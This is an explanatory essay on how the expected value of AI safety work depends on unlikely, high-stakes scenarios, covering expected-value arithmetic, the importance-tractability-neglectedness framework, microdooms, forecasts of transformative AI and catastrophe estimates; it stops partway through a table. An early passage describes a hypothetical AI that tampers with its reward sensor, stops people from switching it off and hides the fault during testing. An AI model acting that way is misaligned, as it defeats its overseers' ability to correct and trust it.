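# How the expected importance of AI safety work depends on tail scenarios of transformative AI

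## AI safety, transformative AI and expected value

AI safety work is research, engineering and policy meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of it addresses products already in use, such as chatbots that give bad medical advice, and some prepares for systems far more powerful than today's. Many people who rank AI safety work above other causes, such as global health, do so because of scenarios they think unlikely, in which AI transforms the world, something goes badly wrong, and nobody can undo the damage. They believe the loss would be so large that even a small probability of it outweighs the good the same effort would do elsewhere.

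### The main terms

*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives an example of technical safety work. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a numerical reward. DeepMind trained a program to play Atari games this way, with the game score as the reward. A more capable system that could act outside the game might get a high score by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward, then stop anyone from switching the system off. Such a system could behave well in every test and show the fault only after release. Safety researchers look for training methods that make a system pursue the actual goal instead of a signal it can corrupt.

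*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) deliberately defined the term by AI's effects, so a system can qualify while lacking many human abilities. He also gave conditions that are easier to check, such as AI that can do the tasks behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016, unaided and at about the cost of human labor. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal have since set the threshold at a rise in productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical average.

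In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modeled an extreme case for the United States in which, by 2030, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In their modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. They assign no probability to either case and leave catastrophic risks out of the model, so their figures describe how large the change could be but not how dangerous it could be.

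An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave an early AI example in which people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people could instead remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over where civilization goes. They also insist that permanence must be proved separately. A disaster that killed billions would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors kept their freedom of action and could rebuild.

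A *near-term application* is an AI system in use now or soon, considered for its ordinary benefits and harms. For example, software that reads medical scans can make diagnosis faster and more accurate, but it can also miss a tumor. Both effects matter a great deal to patients, but neither threatens humanity's future.

### Where the argument came from

Bostrom's 2002 paper described any risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly each would suffer) and its probability. Existential risks are those with global scope and terminal intensity. Bostrom listed many such risks and ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the ways humanity might suddenly die out, below nuclear war and the misuse of nanotechnology. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion.

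A year later, Bostrom (2003) compared the value of speed and safety in developing technology for a utilitarian who wants to bring about as many worthwhile lives as possible. Delay in settling other star systems loses potential lives, because stars that could support people burn unused in the meantime. His most conservative estimate was a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. He still concluded that a utilitarian should put safety first, because galaxies last for billions of years and no realistic policy would shift the date of settlement by more than some decades, whereas extinction forfeits the entire period. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom thought the case for safety was less clear-cut for people who care only about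 those who are alive now or will exist anyway.

None of this was specific to AI, and it did not tell funders what to support. Karnofsky applied it to AI funding, after years of suspicion towards this kind of calculation. He had co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator that prefers strong evidence, and in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) he argued that donors who justify their giving with explicit expected-value formulas often make a fundamental mistake. But Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, said in 2016 that it would fund projects more than 90 percent likely to fail, as long as the potential good was large enough.

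Karnofsky argued that year that a funder should ask of any cause, "What are the most extreme scenarios, importance-wise, even if they're unlikely?" He thought the best imaginable result for AI, unlike that for most causes, might compare with the industrial revolution. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more, with moderate confidence. A one-in-ten chance divides the expected value of preparing by ten, but he judged that the stakes exceeded those of Open Philanthropy's work on US policy by more than enough to make up for this. He thought self-driving cars, surveillance and automation could also matter a great deal without being transformative, but concluded that most of the cause's importance came from transformative AI.

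He hedged this conclusion heavily. His impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, given the precautions he expected people to take. He also worried that he and his closest advisers formed an echo chamber, so his team tested the idea on outsiders, asking for 35 conversations with AI researchers and getting 25. They met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected. This is modest support at best, because some of the researchers they thought most likely to object declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had spent little time on the question.

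This reasoning has since spread beyond philanthropy. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a September 2025 conference where they told economists to assume that AI matching the brightest human minds exists, and to work out the consequences. They acknowledged that the timing and feasibility of such AI were uncertain, but argued that the exercise was worthwhile because the scenario has a non-zero probability and very large implications.

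### Expected value and the two senses of "tail"

The *expected value* of an action is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where the p's are the probabilities, which add up to 1, and the v's are the values. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* has a simple illustration. One grant of $1 million will certainly prevent 500 early deaths. Another, of the same size, has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Since 0.1 × 5,000 is also 500, a funder who goes by expected value has no reason to prefer either. Coefficient Giving has no built-in preference either and funds both kinds. It does grant that uncertainty about an estimate can be a practical reason to favor the safer option, because its staff suspect that their models and intuitions are too optimistic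 more often than too pessimistic, and because failed bets can have real costs.

The *expected importance* of AI safety work is the expected value of what that work changes, taken over all scenarios, from ones where AI turns out to be an ordinary technology to ones where it threatens everyone. Estimating this value requires deciding how much attention to give the tail scenarios.

A *tail scenario* is an outcome far from the typical one, usually judged improbable, whose consequences are extreme. Statisticians use "tail" for the thin ends of a distribution, and in many familiar cases thin and far go together. Very tall people are rare, for instance, and the taller the rarer. In arguments about AI the two properties can separate:

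- **Low probability.** A fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. This is a tail event in the sense of being rare, and usually nothing of consequence follows from it.
- **Extreme value.** Suppose that someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30 percent. The catastrophe is extreme in its consequences, but an event with nearly a one-in-three chance is not a remote possibility.

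The difference matters because objections to the argument often apply to only one property. Someone who distrusts decisions based on tiny probabilities can object when the estimate is one in a million but not, on those grounds, when it is 30 percent. Someone who thinks the stakes are exaggerated can object in either case.

### An invented example

Suppose a program of AI safety work has three possible outcomes. The figures below are made up, and a "unit" is any fixed amount of good.

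| What happens | Probability | Good done (units) | Probability × good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only near-term applications matter | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| Transformative AI arrives and the work counts | 2% | 10,000 | 200 |
| The work achieves nothing | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected value** | | | **209** |

The expected value is 209 units, of which 200, about 96 percent, come from an outcome with a 2 percent probability. The typical result is 10 units. The expected value is an average over the possible outcomes and does not match any row of the table, so nobody who runs the program will observe it.

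This makes the program hard to judge afterwards. Nine times in ten it will do 10 units of good, and an observer may conclude that its staff overrated their work. But the staff and a critic who put the chance of the transformative outcome at one in a million would both have predicted 10 units as the usual result, so a single ordinary outcome is very weak evidence about which of them had the better estimate.

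The near-term outcome contributes 9 units of expected value, and the transformative outcome contributes its probability times 10,000. Transformative AI therefore supplies more than half of the total as long as its probability is above 0.09 percent, so it would still do so if the 2 percent estimate were twenty times too high. If the probability stays at 2 percent, the stakes would have to fall from 10,000 units to below 450 before the near-term outcome contributed more.

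The total expected value is much less stable than the tail's share of it. If the probability of the transformative outcome is 1 percent instead of 2, the expected value falls from 209 to 109. At 0.09 percent, it is 18. Someone can be quite sure that the tail contributes most of the expected value and still be unsure, by a factor of ten, how much good the work does. Whether 18 units would justify the effort depends on what else the same people and money could achieve.

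The table also leaves out the possibility of harm. Karnofsky thought that people trying to help in this field could easily do damage, for instance by stirring up alarm that leads to premature regulation. Suppose one of the eight percentage points in the third row represents work that backfires and does 10,000 units of harm. That harm alone lowers the expected value by 100 units. A small chance of a very bad result matters as much as an equal chance of a very good one, so an estimate that includes only the good tail will be too high.

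If the probability of the transformative outcome is raised to 30 percent and that of the near-term outcome is lowered to 62 percent, the expected value rises to about 3,006 units, nearly all of it from transformative AI. The transformative outcome is still extreme in value, but its probability is no longer small. Someone who accepts these figures can therefore favor the work without being willing to bet on improbable outcomes.

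The example's result depends almost entirely on the 2 percent and the 10,000. The 2 percent combines at least two judgments: how likely transformative AI is to arrive and create a serious danger, and how likely the work is to make the difference if it does. Chances of 10 percent and 20 percent give 2 percent, as do 80 percent and 2.5 percent. Someone who thinks the danger is probable but the work is very unlikely to succeed can therefore arrive at the same figure as someone who thinks the danger is unlikely but has more hope for the work. In 2016, Karnofsky already found very large differences of opinion about the danger.

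The figure of 10,000 depends on whose lives count. An estimate based only on people alive today is limited by their number and their remaining years. If future generations are included, 10,000 is tiny compared with Bostrom's figure of trillions of lives per second.

It is also unclear whether the average is the right guide. A funder who makes a hundred independent grants, each with a 10 percent chance of success, can expect about ten successes, and the portfolio's results will usually be fairly close to the average. But transformative AI arrives once or not at all, so the program in the table gets a single draw, and its most likely result is 10. Better forecasts could improve the 2 percent estimate, but they would not settle whether to act on the average of 209 or the most likely result of 10.

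## Importance as the size of a problem and as the difference work makes

The 2 percent in the invented example combined a judgment of how likely a danger is with a judgment of how likely the work is to remove it. Funders and career advisers have a standard method for separating such judgments. They estimate a cause's importance, tractability and neglectedness, then multiply the three. "Importance" means something narrower in this method than in most conversations about AI, and some disagreements about AI safety work come from confusing the two meanings.

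### The three-factor framework

Coefficient Giving created the framework as an informal guide. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours developed a quantitative version with staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and describes it in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. *Importance* (80,000 Hours calls it "scale") is the good that solving the entire problem would do. *Tractability* ("solvability") is the share of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. *Neglectedness* depends on how many people and dollars the problem already has. The fewer there are, the larger the proportional increase from adding one more.

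The three factors appear as ratios in *Against neglectedness*, an essay arguing that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so both cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar.

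Suppose that solving a problem completely would do 1 million units of good, that the world spends $100 million a year on it, and that doubling this spending would solve 5 percent of it. Solving each percent does 10,000 units of good. A 1 percent increase in spending costs $1 million and solves about 0.05 percent of the problem, so an extra $1 million does about 500 units of good. If the world already spent $1 billion a year and doubling that still solved 5 percent, an extra $1 million would do about 50 units of good.

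In symbols, let I be the value of solving the whole problem, R the resources it receives now, and p(r) the share of it that total resources r would solve. The value of the next dollar is

I × p′(R) = I × [R × p′(R)] × (1/R)

where p′(R) is the slope of p at the present level of spending. The bracket is tractability, and 1/R is neglectedness. If nobody works on a problem, 1/R is very large, but if nobody knows how to make progress either, p is flat and the next dollar still does nothing. *Evaluation Frameworks*, another essay on choosing causes, therefore treats the three factors as a proxy for what a donor wants to know, the true marginal impact of a contribution. People use the proxy because they often find the parts easier to estimate than the whole.

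Tractability is usually the hardest part to estimate because it requires a prediction. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling the resources might reduce the damage by 10 to 100 percent where progress is easy, and by 1 percent where it is slow. 80,000 Hours scores tractability by expected value, so research that will probably fail can still score well, and tail outcomes affect tractability as well as importance.

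The answer also depends on how broadly one defines the problem. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of global health, and someone with a favorite cause can improve its score by defining it narrowly. AI safety is well funded if it includes everything companies do to make chatbots reliable, but it has much less funding if it includes only the prevention of existential catastrophe. Either definition works as long as all three estimates use the same one.

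### Two meanings of importance

Someone who calls AI safety important may mean I, the size of the whole problem, or I × p′(R), the good that more work would do. The two can differ, and 80,000 Hours gives ageing as an example. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes study how to prevent it, but many scientists think prevention would be very hard. Childhood vaccination works extremely well, but governments and large foundations already pay for it, so an additional donor makes less difference.

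Two people can also agree about the size of AI risk and disagree about the value of working on it. Suppose both have a *p(doom)*, or personal probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, of 30 percent. One thinks that doubling today's effort would remove a tenth of the risk. The other thinks that researchers have no idea where to begin and that doubling the effort would remove only a thousandth, so their estimates of the work's value differ a hundredfold. People who disagree about the size of the risk can also agree about the value of the work, like those who reach the invented example's 2 percent by different routes.

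The philosopher Elliott Thornley published an extreme version of this in 2026. In his thought experiment, God will flip a fair coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for a passer-by's wallet. The passer-by thinks the stranger almost certainly cannot do this. The stranger replies that hell is hardly a remote possibility, since it has a 50 percent probability. This is true, but it is no reason to hand over the wallet, because doing so would barely change that probability.

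Thornley thinks an individual's chance of making a difference through AI safety work is high enough to matter, because the outcome is still open and his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. He therefore rejects the comparison critics often make between this work and Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in decision theory about minuscule chances of enormous rewards. He also rejects supporters' common reply that the comparison fails because p(doom) is high, since a high p(doom) does not show that any particular person can lower it.

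This is weak evidence that individual influence is large, because equally short chains connect many other people to the same few decision-makers, including people who want the opposite decision. It is better evidence that the influence is not as tiny as in the story. Suppose humanity's combined efforts could lower the risk by ten percentage points, and all 8 billion people had an equal share in this. Each person would lower the risk by one in 80 billion, which amounts to a tenth of a life in expectation when 8 billion lives are at stake. Someone who works on the problem full time presumably has a much larger share.

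Several commenters defended the supporters' reply. They argued that a high p(doom) mostly settles what a government should do, since few people doubt that a government could reduce a large risk if it tried. One added that thousands of small contributions can add up to a large reduction. Dismissing each one as too small would forgo the entire reduction.

### Microdooms and diminishing returns

People who estimate an individual's effect on AI risk sometimes use the *microdoom*, a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. With about 8 billion people alive, averting one microdoom of extinction risk saves 8,000 of them in expectation. GiveWell's top charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so saving as many people through them would cost about $40 million. The conversion works only for a catastrophe that would kill nearly everyone now alive, not for a permanent loss of control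 that people survived.

The number of microdooms a project averts also depends on the period that the probability covers. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warned against calculating with cumulative risk over the whole future instead of risk in a given period. Suppose that humanity faces a 20 percent chance of extinction in every century. A project that lowers this century's risk to 19 percent averts 10,000 microdooms this century. But because the later risks remain, the chance of surviving ten centuries rises only from 10.74 to 10.87 percent, so the project averts about 1,300 microdooms over that period. Two people who agree about what a project achieves this century can therefore give very different numbers of microdooms.

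Dividing the estimated number of microdooms the whole field averts by the number of people in it gives an average, which overstates the effect of one more researcher if people do the most promising work first. The researcher Carl Shulman raised this objection to one calculation of this kind, noting that 500 people would probably have a lot more than half the chance of success that 1,000 people would. He suggested a model in which each doubling of cumulative effort, adjusted for quality, removes a fixed percentage of the risk over some range, and used 5 to 10 percent as an illustration.

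If each doubling removes a share c of the risk, then raising total effort from x₀ to x leaves

risk(x) = risk(x₀) × (1 − c)^log₂(x/x₀)

and one more unit of effort removes about k × risk(x)/x, where k is 0.07 if c is 5 percent and 0.15 if c is 10 percent. The table uses 10 percent and invented starting figures. For simplicity, it treats the number of researchers as the measure of effort.

| Researchers | Remaining risk | Microdooms averted per person added since the previous row |
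|---|---|---|
| 125 | 10% | |
| 250 | 9% | 80 |
| 500 | 8.1% | 36 |
| 1,000 | 7.29% | 16 |

The 875 people who joined after the first 125 averted 27,100 microdooms, an average of 31 each. The next person to join averts about 11. If a doubling removes only 5 percent of the risk, the average is 16 and the next person averts about 6.

Six microdooms still correspond to about 50,000 present lives, so diminishing returns do not by themselves make the effect small. The result depends mainly on the assumption that a doubling removes as much as 5 percent, which nobody has measured. The smooth curve is also an assumption. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns diminish roughly logarithmically in most problem areas but may increase within an organization, where a tenth colleague can make the other nine more productive.

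Researchers also differ greatly in how much they accomplish. If a tenth of them do nine tenths of the useful work, each of the others does on average only about a ninth as much as the field's mean. Someone who does not know which group they will join can reasonably use the mean, but should revise the estimate as they learn more about their abilities. They should also subtract what another applicant would have achieved in the same job.

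### Worlds where the work makes no difference

The value of safety work also varies from one scenario to another. A scenario's contribution to expected importance is

probability of the scenario × what is at stake in it × the difference that the work makes in it

Here is another invented example, in which the stakes are the same throughout and an additional program of work changes the risk in each scenario:

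| Scenario | Probability | Risk without the program | Risk with the program | Reduction in overall risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe anyway | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.025 |
| Undecided | 30% | 50% | 45% | 1.5 |
| Doomed anyway | 20% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.02 |

Someone with these beliefs has a p(doom) of about 35 percent, and more than half of it comes from the world that is doomed anyway. But 97 percent of the program's value comes from the undecided world. If this person moves 20 percentage points of probability from "undecided" to "doomed anyway", their p(doom) rises to 45 percent and the program's value falls by nearly two thirds.

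Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, found a milder version of this effect in an economic model of an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving some computing power from customers to safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in a dangerous world, and from 25 to 14 percent in a less dangerous one. The starting risk is three times as high in the dangerous world, but the reduction is only about twice as large (24 points against 11). These numbers come from a calibrated simulation, so they illustrate a relationship and do not measure what safety research achieves.

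Both results are close to what halving the total hazard would give. A 25 percent chance of survival is like having to win two coin flips, and removing one flip raises the chance to 50 percent. The same halving lowers a risk of 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and a risk of 99.99 percent only to 99 percent. The gain is largest, at 25 percentage points, when the risk starts at 75 percent, and it shrinks as the starting risk approaches 0 or 100 percent.

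Some people conclude that they should plan only for worlds in which their work could succeed, which is reasonable as long as they keep track of how probable those worlds are. Each convenient assumption, such as "companies will cooperate" or "the crucial problem is the one I study", makes the work look more useful but the scenario less likely. Other work is also worth less in worlds where catastrophe is unavoidable. A bed net that saves a child from malaria in such a world extends the child's life only until the catastrophe, so a comparison of AI safety with global health should use the same scenarios for both.

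### How the arrival date changes which work pays

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) applied this kind of weighting to the date of human-level AI. He compared work that helps if such AI arrives "soon" (within twenty years) with work that helps if it arrives "later" (in the fifty years after that). He valued each kind of work by multiplying the probability of its scenario by the chance that an extra unit of work would solve the problem in time.

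To estimate that chance, he reasoned that nobody knows even roughly how hard the problem is, so the probability of solving it should rise with the logarithm of total effort. An extra unit then adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work that people will have done by the time they need a solution. He also included a factor n for how relevant today's work will turn out to be, since people understand nearby problems better than distant ones. This gives

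value(soon) / value(later) = [p(soon) / p(later)] × [n(soon) / n(later)] × [r(later) / r(soon)]

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late arrival, and that late arrival would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work did about three times as much good if it addressed early arrival, even though that scenario was less likely.

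This calculation assumes that work done today does not affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that both fields grow exponentially and that an extra 1 percent of work now remains an extra 1 percent until the end. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has received so far, and the median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

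He expected the truth to lie between these two results. The individual estimates varied so much that combining the lowest answers to each question gives a ratio of 0.12 under the no-growth assumption, and combining the highest gives about 150. The estimate of 0.22 dates from 2015, when, by his account, almost everyone thought late arrival much more likely. Someone who now considers the two periods equally likely and keeps the other medians gets ratios of 15 and 3, which both favor preparing for early arrival.

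The arrival date of human-level AI affects which work is best as well as how much it is worth. If human-level AI is close, direct research on safety problems is worth more, even if it requires guesses about what the systems will look like. If it is decades away, there is time for recruiting and training people to produce results. The Global Priorities Project, with which Cotton-Barratt was also affiliated, proposed a fuller model of marginal cost-effectiveness that would cover the arrival date, the design of the first human-level system, and whether better systems would soon replace it. According to the project abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, the researchers planned to use past predictions to test how well people foresee useful precautions, and to combine everything into one probability distribution over scenarios. The institute supported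 Cotton-Barratt's work on the subject with a grant of $119,670.

### How neglected AI safety is now

By a rough count, about 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organizations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Somewhat more than half did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, advocacy and similar tasks. The true number of people working on AI safety is higher, because the count leaves out many researchers whose universities or employers do not call the work "AI safety".

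Funding has grown faster. The thirteen funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals count some money twice, and the 2026 figure includes $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has budgeted for catastrophic risks of all kinds. Neither includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The growth is still clear from the spending of Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million committed in 2024 to technical safety, security and building up the field, and Manifund puts the 2025 figure at $351 million.

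If returns are logarithmic and annual spending is a fair measure of effort, a threefold increase means the next dollar does about a third as much good as it would have a year earlier. The drop is smaller if cumulative effort is the better measure. Under Cotton-Barratt's reasoning, anyone who expected the increase should already have lowered their estimate, since r includes future work. AI safety spending also remains small next to spending on other causes. The $1.85 billion is less than 1 percent of the roughly $300 billion a year that 80,000 Hours estimates the world spends on global health.

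Money and people need not be equally scarce. Manifund estimates that the thirteen funders together have about 140 staff working on AI safety, or one for every $13 million they expect to give away in 2026. Another person who can find good projects may now be worth much more than another million dollars.

Much more money may follow. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since gone public. It has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. How much of this will go to AI safety is unknown, but a twentieth of the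 $40 billion, or $2 billion, would exceed the total that Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give in 2026.

A crash in the value of AI companies could take much of this money away. When *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) raised this possibility, one person replied that it might not matter much, because funding would be worth far less if AI had slowed down. The reply makes sense if we consider only when the money arrives, since it comes mainly when AI is advancing quickly, and that is when safety work has the most to do. But safety work also has the most funding then, so each dollar does less. Stan raises a different worry, that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on investors' valuations of those companies.

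### Work that raises the risk

Thornley's stranger either fixes the coin or does nothing. One commenter pointed out that AI safety work is different, because a small chance of preventing a catastrophe comes with a small chance of causing one. The commenter added that most people in the field seem to think some respected projects increase the danger, though they disagree about which ones.

Safety work could also increase the risk from AI. Good test results may persuade a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Researchers may publish an insight that helps others build more powerful systems. Fixing minor failures may remove the warnings that would have led governments to act. Some observers also think that early concern about AI risk helped lead to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, and so sped up the technology.

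In the formula for the next dollar's value, p′(R) would then be negative, and the dollar would do more harm the larger the problem is. A project's net benefit is the number of microdooms it averts minus the number it causes. If a project is expected to avert ten and cause eight, the net benefit is two, but it falls to zero if the true harm is 25% higher than estimated. If the same project were expected to cause only one, the same percentage error would reduce the net benefit only from 9 to 8.75. For projects with large effects in both directions, finding out which effect is larger is worth more than refining the estimate of p(doom).

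Funders have begun to deal openly with disputes over whether a grant would do more good than harm. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that concentrates on existential risk from AI, set up a panel of nine outside organizations to give non-binding opinions on disputed proposals. According to Manifund, the fund asked them to judge 30 to 35 proposed grants as positive or negative, or to abstain. The fund's main round that year recommended 115 grants, so the number of disputed proposals was substantial.

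Research can also hold the field back without directly raising the risk, by occupying people who could have done something more useful. In a discussion that Braun (2026) began in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a commenter posting as Buck judged for this reason that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers, had probably been "pretty bad" for AI safety overall. Interpretability research may have averted some microdooms and still have been a poor choice, if the same people would have averted more elsewhere. Braun had started the discussion to celebrate researchers whose ambitious projects had not worked out, including projects that others could see were unlikely to lead anywhere, as long as they were not likely to be actively harmful.

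## How likely the extreme scenarios are

Any count of microdooms starts from an estimate of the danger, and that estimate multiplies two probabilities:

P(catastrophe by a given date) = P(transformative AI arrives by then) × P(catastrophe by then, if it arrives)

The formula leaves out catastrophes from weaker AI, which would add a little to the total. Someone who thinks transformative AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving, and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, has a total of 1 percent. If new evidence raises their probability of arrival to 90 percent, the total rises to 9 percent. But someone who already put arrival at 50 percent can at most double their total this way. Any larger increase has to come from a higher probability of catastrophe given arrival.

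Forecasts of the arrival of transformative AI and forecasts of an existential catastrophe from it rest on different kinds of evidence. Forecasters can estimate arrival from trends in what AI systems do, and they often find out within a few years how accurate they were, but nobody has a track record of forecasting existential catastrophes.

### When transformative AI might arrive

In 2016, Karnofsky gave at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Forecasters who follow the field closely now give higher chances over much shorter periods. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses two milestones. A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. On November 10, 2026, Lifland,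 Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

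The biggest reason Lifland and colleagues changed their minds was an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74). In the most aggressive version of their model, the probability of an effect that large by November 2026 was below 4 percent. This acceleration matters because AI that speeds up AI research produces better AI, which can speed up the research further.

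They projected that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in July or September 2027 if AI's "research taste", its judgment about which research to pursue, keeps improving at the recent rate. Extending the speedups that AI developers report in their own work gives mid-2028, and Anthropic's data on how much of its research it has automated give late 2027. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold figure, and a somewhat later date if the runs must also match a slower pace in May.

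These dates agree more closely than independent forecasts would, because several rely on METR's estimate for one company. At the low end of METR's range, the same conversion gives a 1.2-fold acceleration instead of a 1.7-fold one. The group also warned that it had published in a hurry and might have made modeling errors, though it doubted that these would overturn the main conclusion.

In the same month, Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) connects the change to the same development, AI that speeds up AI research and might set off a runaway loop. Sentinel's revision therefore adds less support for an earlier date than it would if it rested on different evidence.

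The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were later. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's human programmers was late 2029, and his 80 percent range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) brought the programming date forward to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. Then an estimate in one METR report moved the group's forecasts by a year or more, and they could move back if that estimate proves wrong.

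Other informed people expected a slower pace. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from AI safety and related fields gave the year by which they thought there was a 50 percent chance that AI could do more than 90 percent of 2025's jobs better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 2033. Part of the difference comes from the definition, which includes physical work. Several respondents said they would have named an earlier year for computer work alone.

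Recent experience favors the faster forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared predictions with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters, people with unusually good measured records of forecasting real events, had underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts' forecasts were better but also too slow. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Company leaders slightly overestimated the pace of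 progress. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months took between six and 18 months.

Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have a large effect on economic output or employment by now. This matters because Karnofsky defined transformative AI by how much it changes the world. If businesses adopt it slowly, AI that outperforms every expert could exist for years before it transforms the economy. Definitions can also be too easy to meet. Forecasters on the website Metaculus once gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by results on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

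Even so, with a 35 percent chance within fourteen months, the arrival of transformative AI is now too likely on these forecasts to count as a tail scenario, though catastrophe may still be one.

### Estimates of catastrophe

Several groups have estimated the probability of catastrophe since 2022. Superforecasters and AI experts did so in a tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues organized, and AI researchers did so in a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. In 2026, a standing panel of AI experts answered related questions for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The 59 leaders who forecast the arrival of AI also estimated existential risk. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked AI systems the question that the AI researchers had answered.

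| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | None given | 5% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 2026 | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
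| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 2026 | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |
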